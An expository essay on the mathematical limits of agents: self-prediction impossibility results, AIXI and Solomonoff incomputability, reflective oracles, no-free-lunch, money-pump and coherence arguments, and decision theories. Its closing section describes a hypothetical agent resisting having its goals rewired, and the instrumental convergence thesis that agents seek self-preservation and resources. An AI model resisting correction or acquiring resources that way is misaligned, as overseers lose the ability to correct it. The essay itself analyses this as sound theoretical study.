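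A program can correctly predict some contrary robots if it forecasts probabilities. Suppose it outputs p, the probability that the robot will go left. If the robot's actual chance of going left varies continuously with p, at least one forecast is exactly right. For example, a robot that goes left with probability 1 − p is contrary, but a forecast of 1/2 describes it correctly. However, a robot that goes right whenever p is at least 1/2, and left otherwise, makes every forecast wrong by at least 1/2.

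### Predictors inside the universe they predict

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore predict the whole future. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) showed that no such intellect can be part of the universe it predicts, even with unlimited computing power.

Wolpert defines an inference device as a pair of functions on the set of possible histories of the universe. One function, X, gives the device's setup, including the question put to it. The other, Y, gives its yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could take, some setup guarantees that the device answers yes when the quantity has that value and no when it doesn't. The definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

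No device can infer its own answer, because one of the setups would have to make it answer yes exactly when it answers no. A device can also fail on a question that doesn't mention it. In a deterministic universe, the laws of physics carry each possible state at 11 o'clock forward to a state at noon. One set of noon states comes from all the 11 o'clock states in which a certain computer's screen shows "yes". Early in the morning, someone asks the computer whether the noon state will lie outside this set. If the screen shows "yes" at 11, the noon state will lie inside the set, and if it shows "no", the noon state will lie outside. Either answer is wrong, even if someone has typed the right answer into the program.

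Laplace could not eliminate blind spots by building a second device to cover the first one's, with an overseer to choose between them. Wolpert (2017) points out in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that the two devices and the overseer together form a single device, which has a blind spot of its own.

A second theorem is that two independent devices cannot infer each other. Devices are independent if any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. Suppose Bob is asked whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob will answer no. They cannot both be right, because Bob is right only if their answers match and Alice is right only if they differ.

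These theorems exclude only guaranteed correctness about everything. For any single quantity that can vary, some device infers it, although a device here is just a pair of functions and may be impossible to build. An agent that could foresee everything except a few facts about its own answers would come very close to what Laplace imagined. The second theorem restricts agents more in practice, because they often need to predict one another. It allows one-way prediction, but in a group of independent devices, at most one can infer all the others.

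### Powerful predictors must be complex

Legg (2006) used the diagonal argument in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* to set a minimum size for good predictors. His predictors are programs that read the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

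For any predictor, there is a program that repeatedly runs it on the sequence so far and adds the opposite of the symbol it predicts. The predictor gets every symbol of this sequence wrong. The program consists of the predictor and a fixed number of extra bits, c, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity must be more than n − c. Making random predictions doesn't avoid the problem, because the program can estimate the odds of each prediction and add the less likely symbol, which limits the predictor to getting about half the symbols right.

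Legg also showed that a predictor of slightly more than n bits is enough. The predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that generate endless sequences. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, waits until that many have produced enough output, and uses the next output of one that fits the data as its prediction.

The bound applies only to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A tiny program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats a billion random bits forever, although that sequence has a complexity of about a billion. The sequences that need a complex predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Given unlimited time, one fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps (except for a finite stretch at the start), and that should include any sequence an agent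 is likely to meet.

The diagonal argument also applies to real predictors, which have limited time. An opponent with slightly more time per symbol can run the predictor and output the opposite of what it predicts, since reversing a symbol takes almost no time. Legg also applied his results to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

His last theorem concerns what anyone can prove about such designs. Above some value of n, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular program learns everything up to complexity n, although such programs exist. Otherwise, a short program could search through all possible proofs and output the first predictor that came with one. That short program would describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which contradicts the minimum size. For reasonable formal systems, Legg put the threshold at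 around 1,000 bits. Trial and error might still produce one of these predictors, but nobody could certify it. (Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's, causes trouble for an agent that wants to prove that its successor is trustworthy.)

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

A simple rule can learn every computable sequence, but no computer can carry it out. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that a predictor should consider every program that could have produced the data and give a program of length L the weight 2^(−L), so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. To find the probability of each possible next symbol, the predictor compares the total weights of the programs that continue the data with each symbol. If the data come from any computable source, the predictions converge to the correct ones.

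*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that M is not computable. If it were, a program could use M to choose, at every step, a symbol with probability at most 1/2 under M. After t symbols, the whole string would have probability at most 2^(−t). But a program k bits long contributes 2^(−k) to the probability M gives its output, so that probability can never fall below 2^(−k). The two bounds contradict each other once t is larger than k.

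A computer can still approach M by running all programs side by side and adding a program's weight to a total whenever that program outputs x. The total climbs towards M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is. Functions that a computer can approach by successive guesses are called limit computable.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. It gives a weight to every environment that a program could generate, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward under those weights. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no version of it is computable. Their proof uses an environment that gives no reward while the agent acts as AIXI would, and gives full reward forever after the first departure. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so AIXI would give it some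 weight w. AIXI would learn that following its own policy brought no reward, while departing from it would have an expected value of at least w. It would therefore have to depart from its own policy, which is impossible.

In its original form, AIXI is not even limit computable, partly because no finite computation can settle whether two actions have exactly the same value. Leike and Hutter showed that an agent is limit computable if it accepts any action within a small margin of the best and uses a corrected formula for rewards over an infinite future. Near-optimal action is computable if the agent knows its environment in advance and the environment is certain never to end. So the main obstacle is requiring one agent to learn to act well in every computable environment. AIXI doesn't fully meet that requirement, because it explores too little to overcome its initial weights, and in some environments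 it never learns to act as well as it could.

### Reflective oracles

AIXI also cannot account for other agents like itself. No program could generate a world that contains a second AIXI, so the first AIXI gives such a world no weight.

Ordinary programs have a similar problem when they predict each other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs and each can predict the other, no pair of choices is stable, because the player about to lose would switch.

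*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the problem by giving both players access to a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", including questions about programs that call the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

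A program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2 and then do the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answered yes, the probability would be 0 and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the probability is exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. The program still contradicts the answer it receives on every run, as the defiant robot did, but the oracle only has to be right about the probability, not about what the program will do on a particular run.

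Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who use such an oracle to maximise their expected utility will play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In matching pennies, for example, each agent plays heads half the time. The proof that a reflective oracle exists uses a fixed-point theorem and doesn't give a practical way to build one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) brings the idea closer to what ordinary computers can do. It describes limit-computable strategies that converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know which game they are in.

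### No free lunch

In *No free lunch theorems for optimization* (1997), Wolpert and William Macready found that all methods of searching for a good solution that never check the same place twice do equally well on average, if every possible problem counts equally.

For example, suppose each of three boxes holds either a coin or nothing, and all eight possible arrangements are equally likely. Whatever a searcher has found so far, exactly half of the arrangements that fit have a coin in any given unopened box. Its findings therefore can't help it choose which box to open next, and every method has a 3/4 chance of finding a coin within two tries. Similarly, if every possible future is equally likely, a thousand sunrises are no evidence that there will be another.

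The theorems, which people often cite to show that general intelligence is impossible, support that conclusion only if the equal weighting describes the world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) stresses that the theorems use this weighting as a mathematical tool and do not recommend it. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when all problems in a set are equally likely, all methods tie on average exactly when shuffling the values of any problem in the set always gives a problem in the set. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of problems meet this condition. With ten boxes, 2,047 of about 10³⁰⁸ do.

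Those counts assume that every set of problems is equally likely, which is no better justified than assuming that every problem is. A better reason to doubt that the condition holds is that real environments have structure. Neighbouring points on a real hillside have similar heights, and shuffling those heights would produce a field of spikes unlike any real landscape. Always stepping uphill is a good way to find high ground on the hillside but works badly among the spikes. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some methods beat others once simpler problems get more weight, as they do in Solomonoff's scheme, although the best methods are computable only in the limit.

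The theorems rule out an agent that learns successfully from experience without favouring some possibilities over others. An agent's success depends on how well this bias fits its surroundings.

### Limited computation

An agent inside its world has far fewer resources than these idealised agents. It cannot hold a complete picture of the world, because the world includes its memory and other things. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ states. If the rest of the world contained just one bit that could vary independently, the world would have twice as many states as the memory, so the agent would have to represent some different states in the same way.

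Time also limits how well an agent can plan. A planner that can choose among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ plans to compare, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion per second. Leike and Hutter note that planning can be undecidable in environments that the agent only partly observes, which means that no program solves every case, however long it runs.

An agent also can't know everything that follows from what it knows. Wolpert gives the example of someone who learns the product of two huge prime numbers. The product determines the primes, so many standard formal models of knowledge imply that this person already knows them, which is absurd. A real agent has to compute what its information implies, and it can't compute all of it.

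An agent must therefore take shortcuts. It can look fewer steps ahead, consider only a sample of plans, store the answers to common problems, or follow a habit that usually works. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead misses dangers that build up slowly, while one that relies on habit does badly when its surroundings change. Which failures matter depends on the environment, so the need for shortcuts does not favour any one design everywhere.

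There are also far more ways to be nearly right than exactly right. Suppose an agent faces 100 yes-or-no choices and scores a point for each one it gets right. Only one policy scores 100, but about 79 million score at least 95. If 95 points are enough to survive, all of them remain possible, and the generating process determines which ones appear.

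## Do consistency requirements force agents to maximise utility?

An agent can also fail because its preferences conflict. It may use up food or money on a series of changes that leave it where it began, and if it keeps doing this it will run out. Many writers, especially on AI, have inferred that any agent that lasts must act as if it maximised expected utility. This means acting as if it gave every outcome a number and always chose the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. This requirement would exclude a huge variety of agents, but nobody has proved every step of the inference.

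### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to swap anything for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units.

| Swap | Holding afterwards | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | 10 |
| A for C | C | 9 |
| C for B | B | 8 |
| B for A | A | 7 |

After three swaps, the agent has what it started with and 3 fewer units. After ten, it has C and no units, even though every swap was an improvement by its own preferences. A series of offers that takes all of an agent's units in this way is called a money pump.

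An agent that knows which offers are coming can avoid this money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, considers a version with exactly three offers, in which only the last swap costs anything. The agent can foresee that if it accepts the second offer, it will also accept the third and end up with A and less money. It prefers C to that outcome, so it declines the second offer, keeps C and pays nothing.

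Gustafsson then rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The agent holds A and knows that it will hear these offers in order, until it accepts one:

1. Pay 1 unit to keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The agent would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept the second offer too. This means that refusing the first offer would leave it with B. It prefers A to B by enough to pay a unit, so it accepts the first offer and pays to keep A, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

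The agent could still avoid losing money by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post, raises an objection of this kind. Gustafsson replies that the agent would have to turn down C at the third offer despite preferring it to A, and that it is irrational to choose against your own preference at the moment of choice. He may be right about what is rational, but irrational agents can exist, and one that refuses every trade would not lose money.

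### What the theorems assume and prove

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem about expected utility in the 1940s. Its four axioms concern preferences between lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
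- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when it gets the same Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of Σpᵢu(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem in which the probabilities also come from the agent's preferences. Neither theorem involves losses or exploiters, so the claim that lasting agents must satisfy the axioms needs a separate argument.

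Gustafsson offers money pumps for this purpose, though he concludes only that rationality requires the axioms. His pump for independence exploits a common pattern of preferences, in which someone prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose they own a ticket with a two-in-three chance of becoming a coin toss for $3 million. If it does, someone will offer them $1 million in place of the toss, and they know they will accept, so keeping the ticket gives them a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They would rather have the one-in-three chance of $3 million, so they pay a small fee now for a ticket that nobody will offer to exchange. They could have had the same odds for free by refusing both offers.

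Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of something better, so the exploiter nearly always gives nothing in return for the money.

Dutch book arguments, which go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, concern beliefs. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. If they treat their confidence as a fair price, they will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. They pay $1.20 in total and get back $1 whether or not it rains. A bookmaker can construct a set of bets with a guaranteed loss if and only if the person's degrees of belief break the rules of probability. According to a related argument about learning, people can avoid a guaranteed loss only by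 making the new probability of a hypothesis equal to its old probability given the evidence. Both arguments assume that people buy and sell bets at the prices their beliefs suggest and judge each bet separately, and neither argument limits what people can want.

The physicist Richard Cox reached the rules of probability in 1946 without using bets, and E. T. Jaynes later built a general account of scientific reasoning on the result. Cox assumed that the plausibility of a claim is a single number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible A is, and how plausible B is once A is granted. Let F be the rule that combines those two numbers. We can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" by grouping either the first two claims or the last two, and a consistent reasoner must get the same answer both ways:

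F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

If F is smooth and increasing, this equation implies that F is multiplication, apart from a change of scale. A similar argument about "not A" shows that the rescaled plausibilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. So consistent degrees of plausibility are probabilities on some scale. Joseph Halpern showed in 1999 that the derivation can fail when there are only finitely many claims, so it needs a further assumption that the possible plausibilities leave no gaps. The derivation also assumes that plausibility is a single number. This makes any two claims comparable, which excludes someone who thinks the chance of rain is "somewhere between 30% and 60%".

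The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to linking waste with expected utility. A policy is dominated if another available policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Suppose a farmer is choosing a crop. Rice scores 8 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, millet scores 2 and 8, and barley scores 4 in both. Tossing a coin between rice and millet gives an average of 5 in either kind of year, so barley is dominated, and it is never the best choice, whatever the probability of a wet year. If barley scored 6 in both, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice whenever the probability of a wet year was between 1/3 and 2/3.

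Wald's theorem generalises this. With finitely many circumstances and actions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises the expected score under some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a chance above zero. These probabilities need not be accurate. For example, if a wet year is possible, a farmer who plants rice in a desert every year has an undominated policy, even though he will probably starve. The theorem also assumes scores that already rank every outcome against every other.

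### There are no coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety often call these results "coherence theorems" and cite them as showing that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the cited results and found that none establishes this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show which preferences fit a utility function, but not what happens to agents with other preferences. Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem concern beliefs. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who overlooked completeness and assumed that an agent without cyclic preferences can rank every option.

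The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied with a short theorem of his own. Suppose an agent names the amount it would pay for every possible swap, and no series of swaps makes it pay to return to where it started. Then if it would pay to go from state A to state B, and from B to C, it would have to be paid to go from C back to A. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. As Shah had noted, an agent that can name a price for every swap also already has complete preferences. Shah granted that no coherence theorems exist in Thornley's sense of the term. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or had just left an assumption unstated.

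Thornley's case depends on the difference between being indifferent and having no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two $10 notes will choose whichever one we add a dollar to. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because if the egg and the album had the same number, the egg plus a dollar would have a higher number than the album.

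*Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) shows how to detect gaps in people's preferences from data on their real choices, by giving each option an upper and a lower utility. The paper applies this method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

### Avoiding the pump without a utility function

Suppose an agent with this gap owns the egg. Someone offers the album in exchange for the egg. If the agent accepts, they will offer to return the egg in exchange for the album and $1. The agent prefers having the egg to having the egg and $1 less, but it has no preference between the album and either of these.

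| Egg for album | Album for egg, with fee | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | (no offer) | egg |
| Accept | Refuse | album |
| Accept | Accept | egg, $1 poorer |

Only the last result is dominated. Thornley proposes a rule that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it previously turned down. When the agent accepted the first swap, it turned down having the egg without paying a fee. Having the egg and paying a fee is worse, so an agent following the rule keeps the album. This doesn't leave the agent worse off by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer the egg with a fee to the album.

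Thornley argued that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent had turned down X, and the rule now made it reject Y, which is worse than X, and take Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so turning down X could only have led to something worse. An agent with foresight would have taken X and never had to choose between Y and Z.

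Gustafsson had anticipated that an agent might avoid the simple pump by being careful, and he constructed a harder one. The agent again holds the egg and hears a series of offers until it accepts one:

1. Pay $1 to keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the agent prefers neither option, so it might take either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting the album with a fee, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to a free album, so a cautious agent would accept the third offer. At the second offer, it would then be choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending up with the egg minus $2, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg minus $1, so the agent accepts and pays $1 for an egg it already had.

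Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. An agent that has turned down the free album won't take the album with a fee, and one that has refused to pay $1 for the egg won't pay $2. So an agent that refuses the first offer can end up only with the free egg or the free album. Gustafsson considers a similar rule, to follow a plan unless you prefer to abandon it, and grants that his argument would fail if rationality required this. He objects that it doesn't, because the free album is gone by the fourth offer, and a lost opportunity is no reason to refuse the album with a fee.

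Even if Gustafsson is right about that, his objection does little to show that agents with gaps must disappear. To last, an agent only has to follow the rule, even if rationality doesn't require it to. The rule does require memory, because the agent must treat the same offer differently depending on what it has turned down.

An agent that gives up completeness still faces some constraints. Gustafsson's pumps against cycles of strict preference and against the reversal in the lottery-ticket example don't rely on completeness, though his pumps for full transitivity and for independence in the form used in the theorem do. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, found that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms replaces the single expected-utility function with a convex set of them, one that includes every weighted average of its members. Roughly, the agent prefers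 one option to another when every function in the set ranks the first higher.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned the idea behind Thornley's rule into a set of theorems. His agents look at the plans still open to them, keep the acceptable ones, and choose any that no other acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. Their preferences don't have to be fully transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference. Petersen proved that these agents never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain, even under uncertainty. He also showed that a simpler rule combined with backward reasoning can fail.

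### Committees and contracts

An agent with gaps in its preferences can behave like a committee whose members each have a veto. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagined a committee in which one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and another wants mushrooms. Both would accept a pizza with both toppings, but neither will let the other's topping replace their own, so the committee keeps whichever single topping it has. Wentworth called the members subagents and argued that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles. His main real example was financial markets, which are very hard to exploit. A market in general has no utility function, because what it buys depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, and that depends on past trades.

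Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that the members of such a committee can gain by agreeing to give up some of their vetoes. In their example, John values anchovy at 1, mushroom at 2 and pepperoni at 3, while David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3. Suppose that on half of all days they hold a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second.

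| Swaps accepted | Pizzas eaten | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | mushroom, anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both | anchovy, pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |
| Only mushroom for anchovy | anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Only anchovy for pepperoni | mushroom, pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Both members do better if they drop both vetoes. When the two offers aren't equally common, they can choose at random whether to drop each veto, with odds that keep the amount of anchovy the same while pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to commit to more complete ones, until a single utility function describes them. They listed several weak points in the argument, including that the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that the members need to agree about which offers are likely.

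Thornley replied that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. In the pizza example, an agent that compared whole policies would reject the first row of the table, because the second is better for both members. It could choose any of the other three rows, since none of them is better than another for both members. An agent can therefore avoid waste even though its preferences are incomplete.

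But each of those three rows also maximises some weighted sum of the two members' utilities. Accepting both swaps is best with equal weights, and a heavy enough weight on either member makes one of the other two rows best. Once the agent has chosen a row, an observer could describe all its swaps with one utility function. A related objection, in a comment under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, is that Petersen's agents complete their preferences at the first step. Petersen replies that a choice isn't a preference. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water might set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it might just as well have gone to the water. Petersen also proved that when new options come as a surprise, the number of options the agent can't compare limits how closely its behaviour can come to resemble that of an agent with complete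 preferences. So a utility function can describe what such an agent did on one occasion without predicting what it will do on the next.

### When inconsistency is costly

Knowing that an agent has a utility function may also tell us very little about it. Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, an argument AI Impacts sets out in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* A robot that only twitches maximises the function that gives 1 to the exact history in which it twitches that way and 0 to every other history. The same argument applies to the agent that pays to go round from A to C to B and back to A, which has lost nothing if going round is what it values.

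Whether a money pump harms an agent depends on what counts as a loss. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. For agents that have to survive, a simpler standard is whether they run out of a resource they need. An animal that runs out of food will die and a trader that runs out of money must stop trading, even if they were happy with every swap.

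Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments reveal a pressure towards pursuing goals consistently, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Shah attacked. Wentworth, who hopes to prove better coherence theorems, has conceded that the existing ones rest on assumptions too strong for real agents, especially humans. One such assumption is that the agent has no internal state, so its preferences can't depend on its past.

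Even a real weakness eliminates an agent only if it causes losses that matter. Gustafsson doesn't assume that money pumps are likely to occur, because he thinks a preference can be irrational even if its owner never meets one. To exploit an agent, a trader has to know its preferences, have the right things to trade, and expect a profit. With the egg and the album, the trader might just end up having swapped one for the other. An agent can also incur losses without being exploited. A bird that prefers each of three bushes to the last one it visited could waste energy flying in circles.

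How much this matters depends on how often it happens and how many resources it takes to prevent. Suppose an animal with cyclic preferences gets caught in a cycle on one day in a thousand, and loses a tenth of that day's food. Over its life it loses 0.01% of its food. If a brain that prevented such cycles used an extra 1% of the animal's energy, it would use about a hundred times as much energy as it saved. In a market full of traders looking to exploit cyclic preferences, an agent with the same preferences could lose all its money in an afternoon.

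## Goals and decision rules that an agent would keep or replace

An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace its own goals or decision rule. An agent with cyclic preferences can last for years if nobody exploits it, but it might remove this flaw if it understands how it works and can rewrite itself. An unstable agent is logically and physically possible and might survive, but it would replace its goals or decision rule once it could.

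*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats stability as a kind of trust. It divides an agent into its successive moments of decision, and defines an earlier moment as trusting a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one. This depends on which modifications are possible, so the same agent can be stable if it can make only small changes to itself and unstable if it can make larger ones.

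### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which an unstable agent does worse. A man with no money is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people offers him a lift to town for 100, which he can withdraw from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver rescues only people he predicts will pay. Suppose the rescue is worth 10,000 to the man.

Once the man is in town, paying gains him nothing, because he is already safe. If he reconsiders then and cares only about what happens next, he will keep the 100. But the driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert, so he ends up with 0, whereas a man who would pay ends up with 9,900. If the first man could change himself before the driver arrived, he would become someone who pays, and he would give up anything less than 9,900 to do it.

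A man who would pay does better even if the driver's predictions are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If the driver predicts correctly with probability p, a man who would pay can expect p × 9,900, and a man who wouldn't can expect (1 − p) × 10,000. The first amount is larger whenever p is above about 0.503.

A contract would also solve the problem. If the man could sign an agreement to forfeit 200 for failing to pay, he would pay in town without changing his decision rule. An agent has a reason to rewrite itself only when it has no easier way to commit its later self to an action.

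### Causal decision theory and Newcomb's problem

An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best expected effects, given what it knows when it acts. It therefore keeps the 100 in town. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has a similar structure. A small box contains $1,000, and a large closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the large one. If a predictor expected the agent to take only the large box, it has already put the $1 million inside. Otherwise, it has left that box empty.

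The causal agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is in them and the small box adds $1,000 either way. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take both boxes average $11,000 and agents that take only one box average $990,000.

Suppose the agent learns on Monday that the predictor will examine it on Tuesday. A change it makes to itself on Monday will affect the prediction, so by its own rule it should turn itself into an agent that takes one box. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one box before the prediction should. He adds that the commitment turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan instead of making a decision. A defender of causal decision theory can therefore accept the commitment and still hold that someone who really is deciding should take both boxes.

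However, the causal agent would not rewrite itself to take one box in every such problem. If another predictor had examined it on Sunday, nothing it did on Monday could affect what was in that predictor's boxes, so it would still plan to take both. The rewritten agent would treat two otherwise identical problems differently depending on when the predictor examined it.

Under evidential decision theory, the main rival theory, an agent chooses the act that it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. An evidential agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is good evidence that the box contains a million dollars. But this theory also goes wrong when the boxes are transparent. In the version that Abram Demski discusses in *Coherent Care*, the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one full. An evidential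 agent that sees a full large box has nothing more to learn about its contents, so it takes both boxes. The predictor knows this, so the agent is very unlikely to see a full large box.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 to deal with problems like these. An updateless agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to doing in its present situation, judged by the beliefs it had before it learned that it was in that situation. In its later version, the theory selects a whole policy π at once:

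π* = the π that maximises E(u | my policy is π),

where u is utility and the agent takes the average E using its prior, meaning its original probabilities.

In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying just loses it $10. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, because it follows the policy that was best before the toss.

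| Situation | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In town after the rescue | keeps the 100 | keeps the 100 | pays |
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Transparent boxes, large one full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | refuses | refuses | pays |

In Dai's first version, an agent chose one action at a time, so it could fail to co-ordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it does better to press red on this one. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once presses green both times.

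Demski and his co-authors proved that an agent of the later kind never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and so does equally well. Some assumption like this is necessary, because no decision rule would be stable in a world that punished agents for staying as they were.

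Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this result, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self. Any realistic agent has to do new thinking as it goes along, and can't know in advance what it will conclude. They also proved a theorem for agents that choose one action at a time, but it needs a further assumption, which they call "bold and unjustifiable", that the agent never falls into a trap like the one with the buttons.

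An updateless agent's decisions also depend heavily on its prior. In counterfactual mugging, it pays only if its original probability of heads was below 10/11, or about 91%. If it started out 95% confident of heads, it will refuse and see no reason to change. Demski considers the need for a prior a drawback of the theory, partly because it is unclear which mathematical truths the prior should already include.

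Some philosophers think the theories don't really conflict. Demski quotes William MacAskill's view that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if one should be the sort of person who co-operates. Demski answers that an agent is a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose, so we can't judge each act alone. On either view, an agent that can rewrite itself in time has a reason to become the sort that co-operates, which is enough to make the original design unstable.

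### Do most goals lead to the same behaviour?

An agent normally judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose an agent that wants only stamps can expect to collect 1,000 of them. If someone rewired it to want coins, it would collect coins instead and end up with hardly any stamps. That outcome is terrible by its current goal, so it will resist the rewiring.

Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals would have reason to preserve those goals, and also to stay in existence, improve their own thinking and acquire resources. Each of these makes an agent better able to get stamps, coins or almost anything else. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis, and concluded that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue these means.

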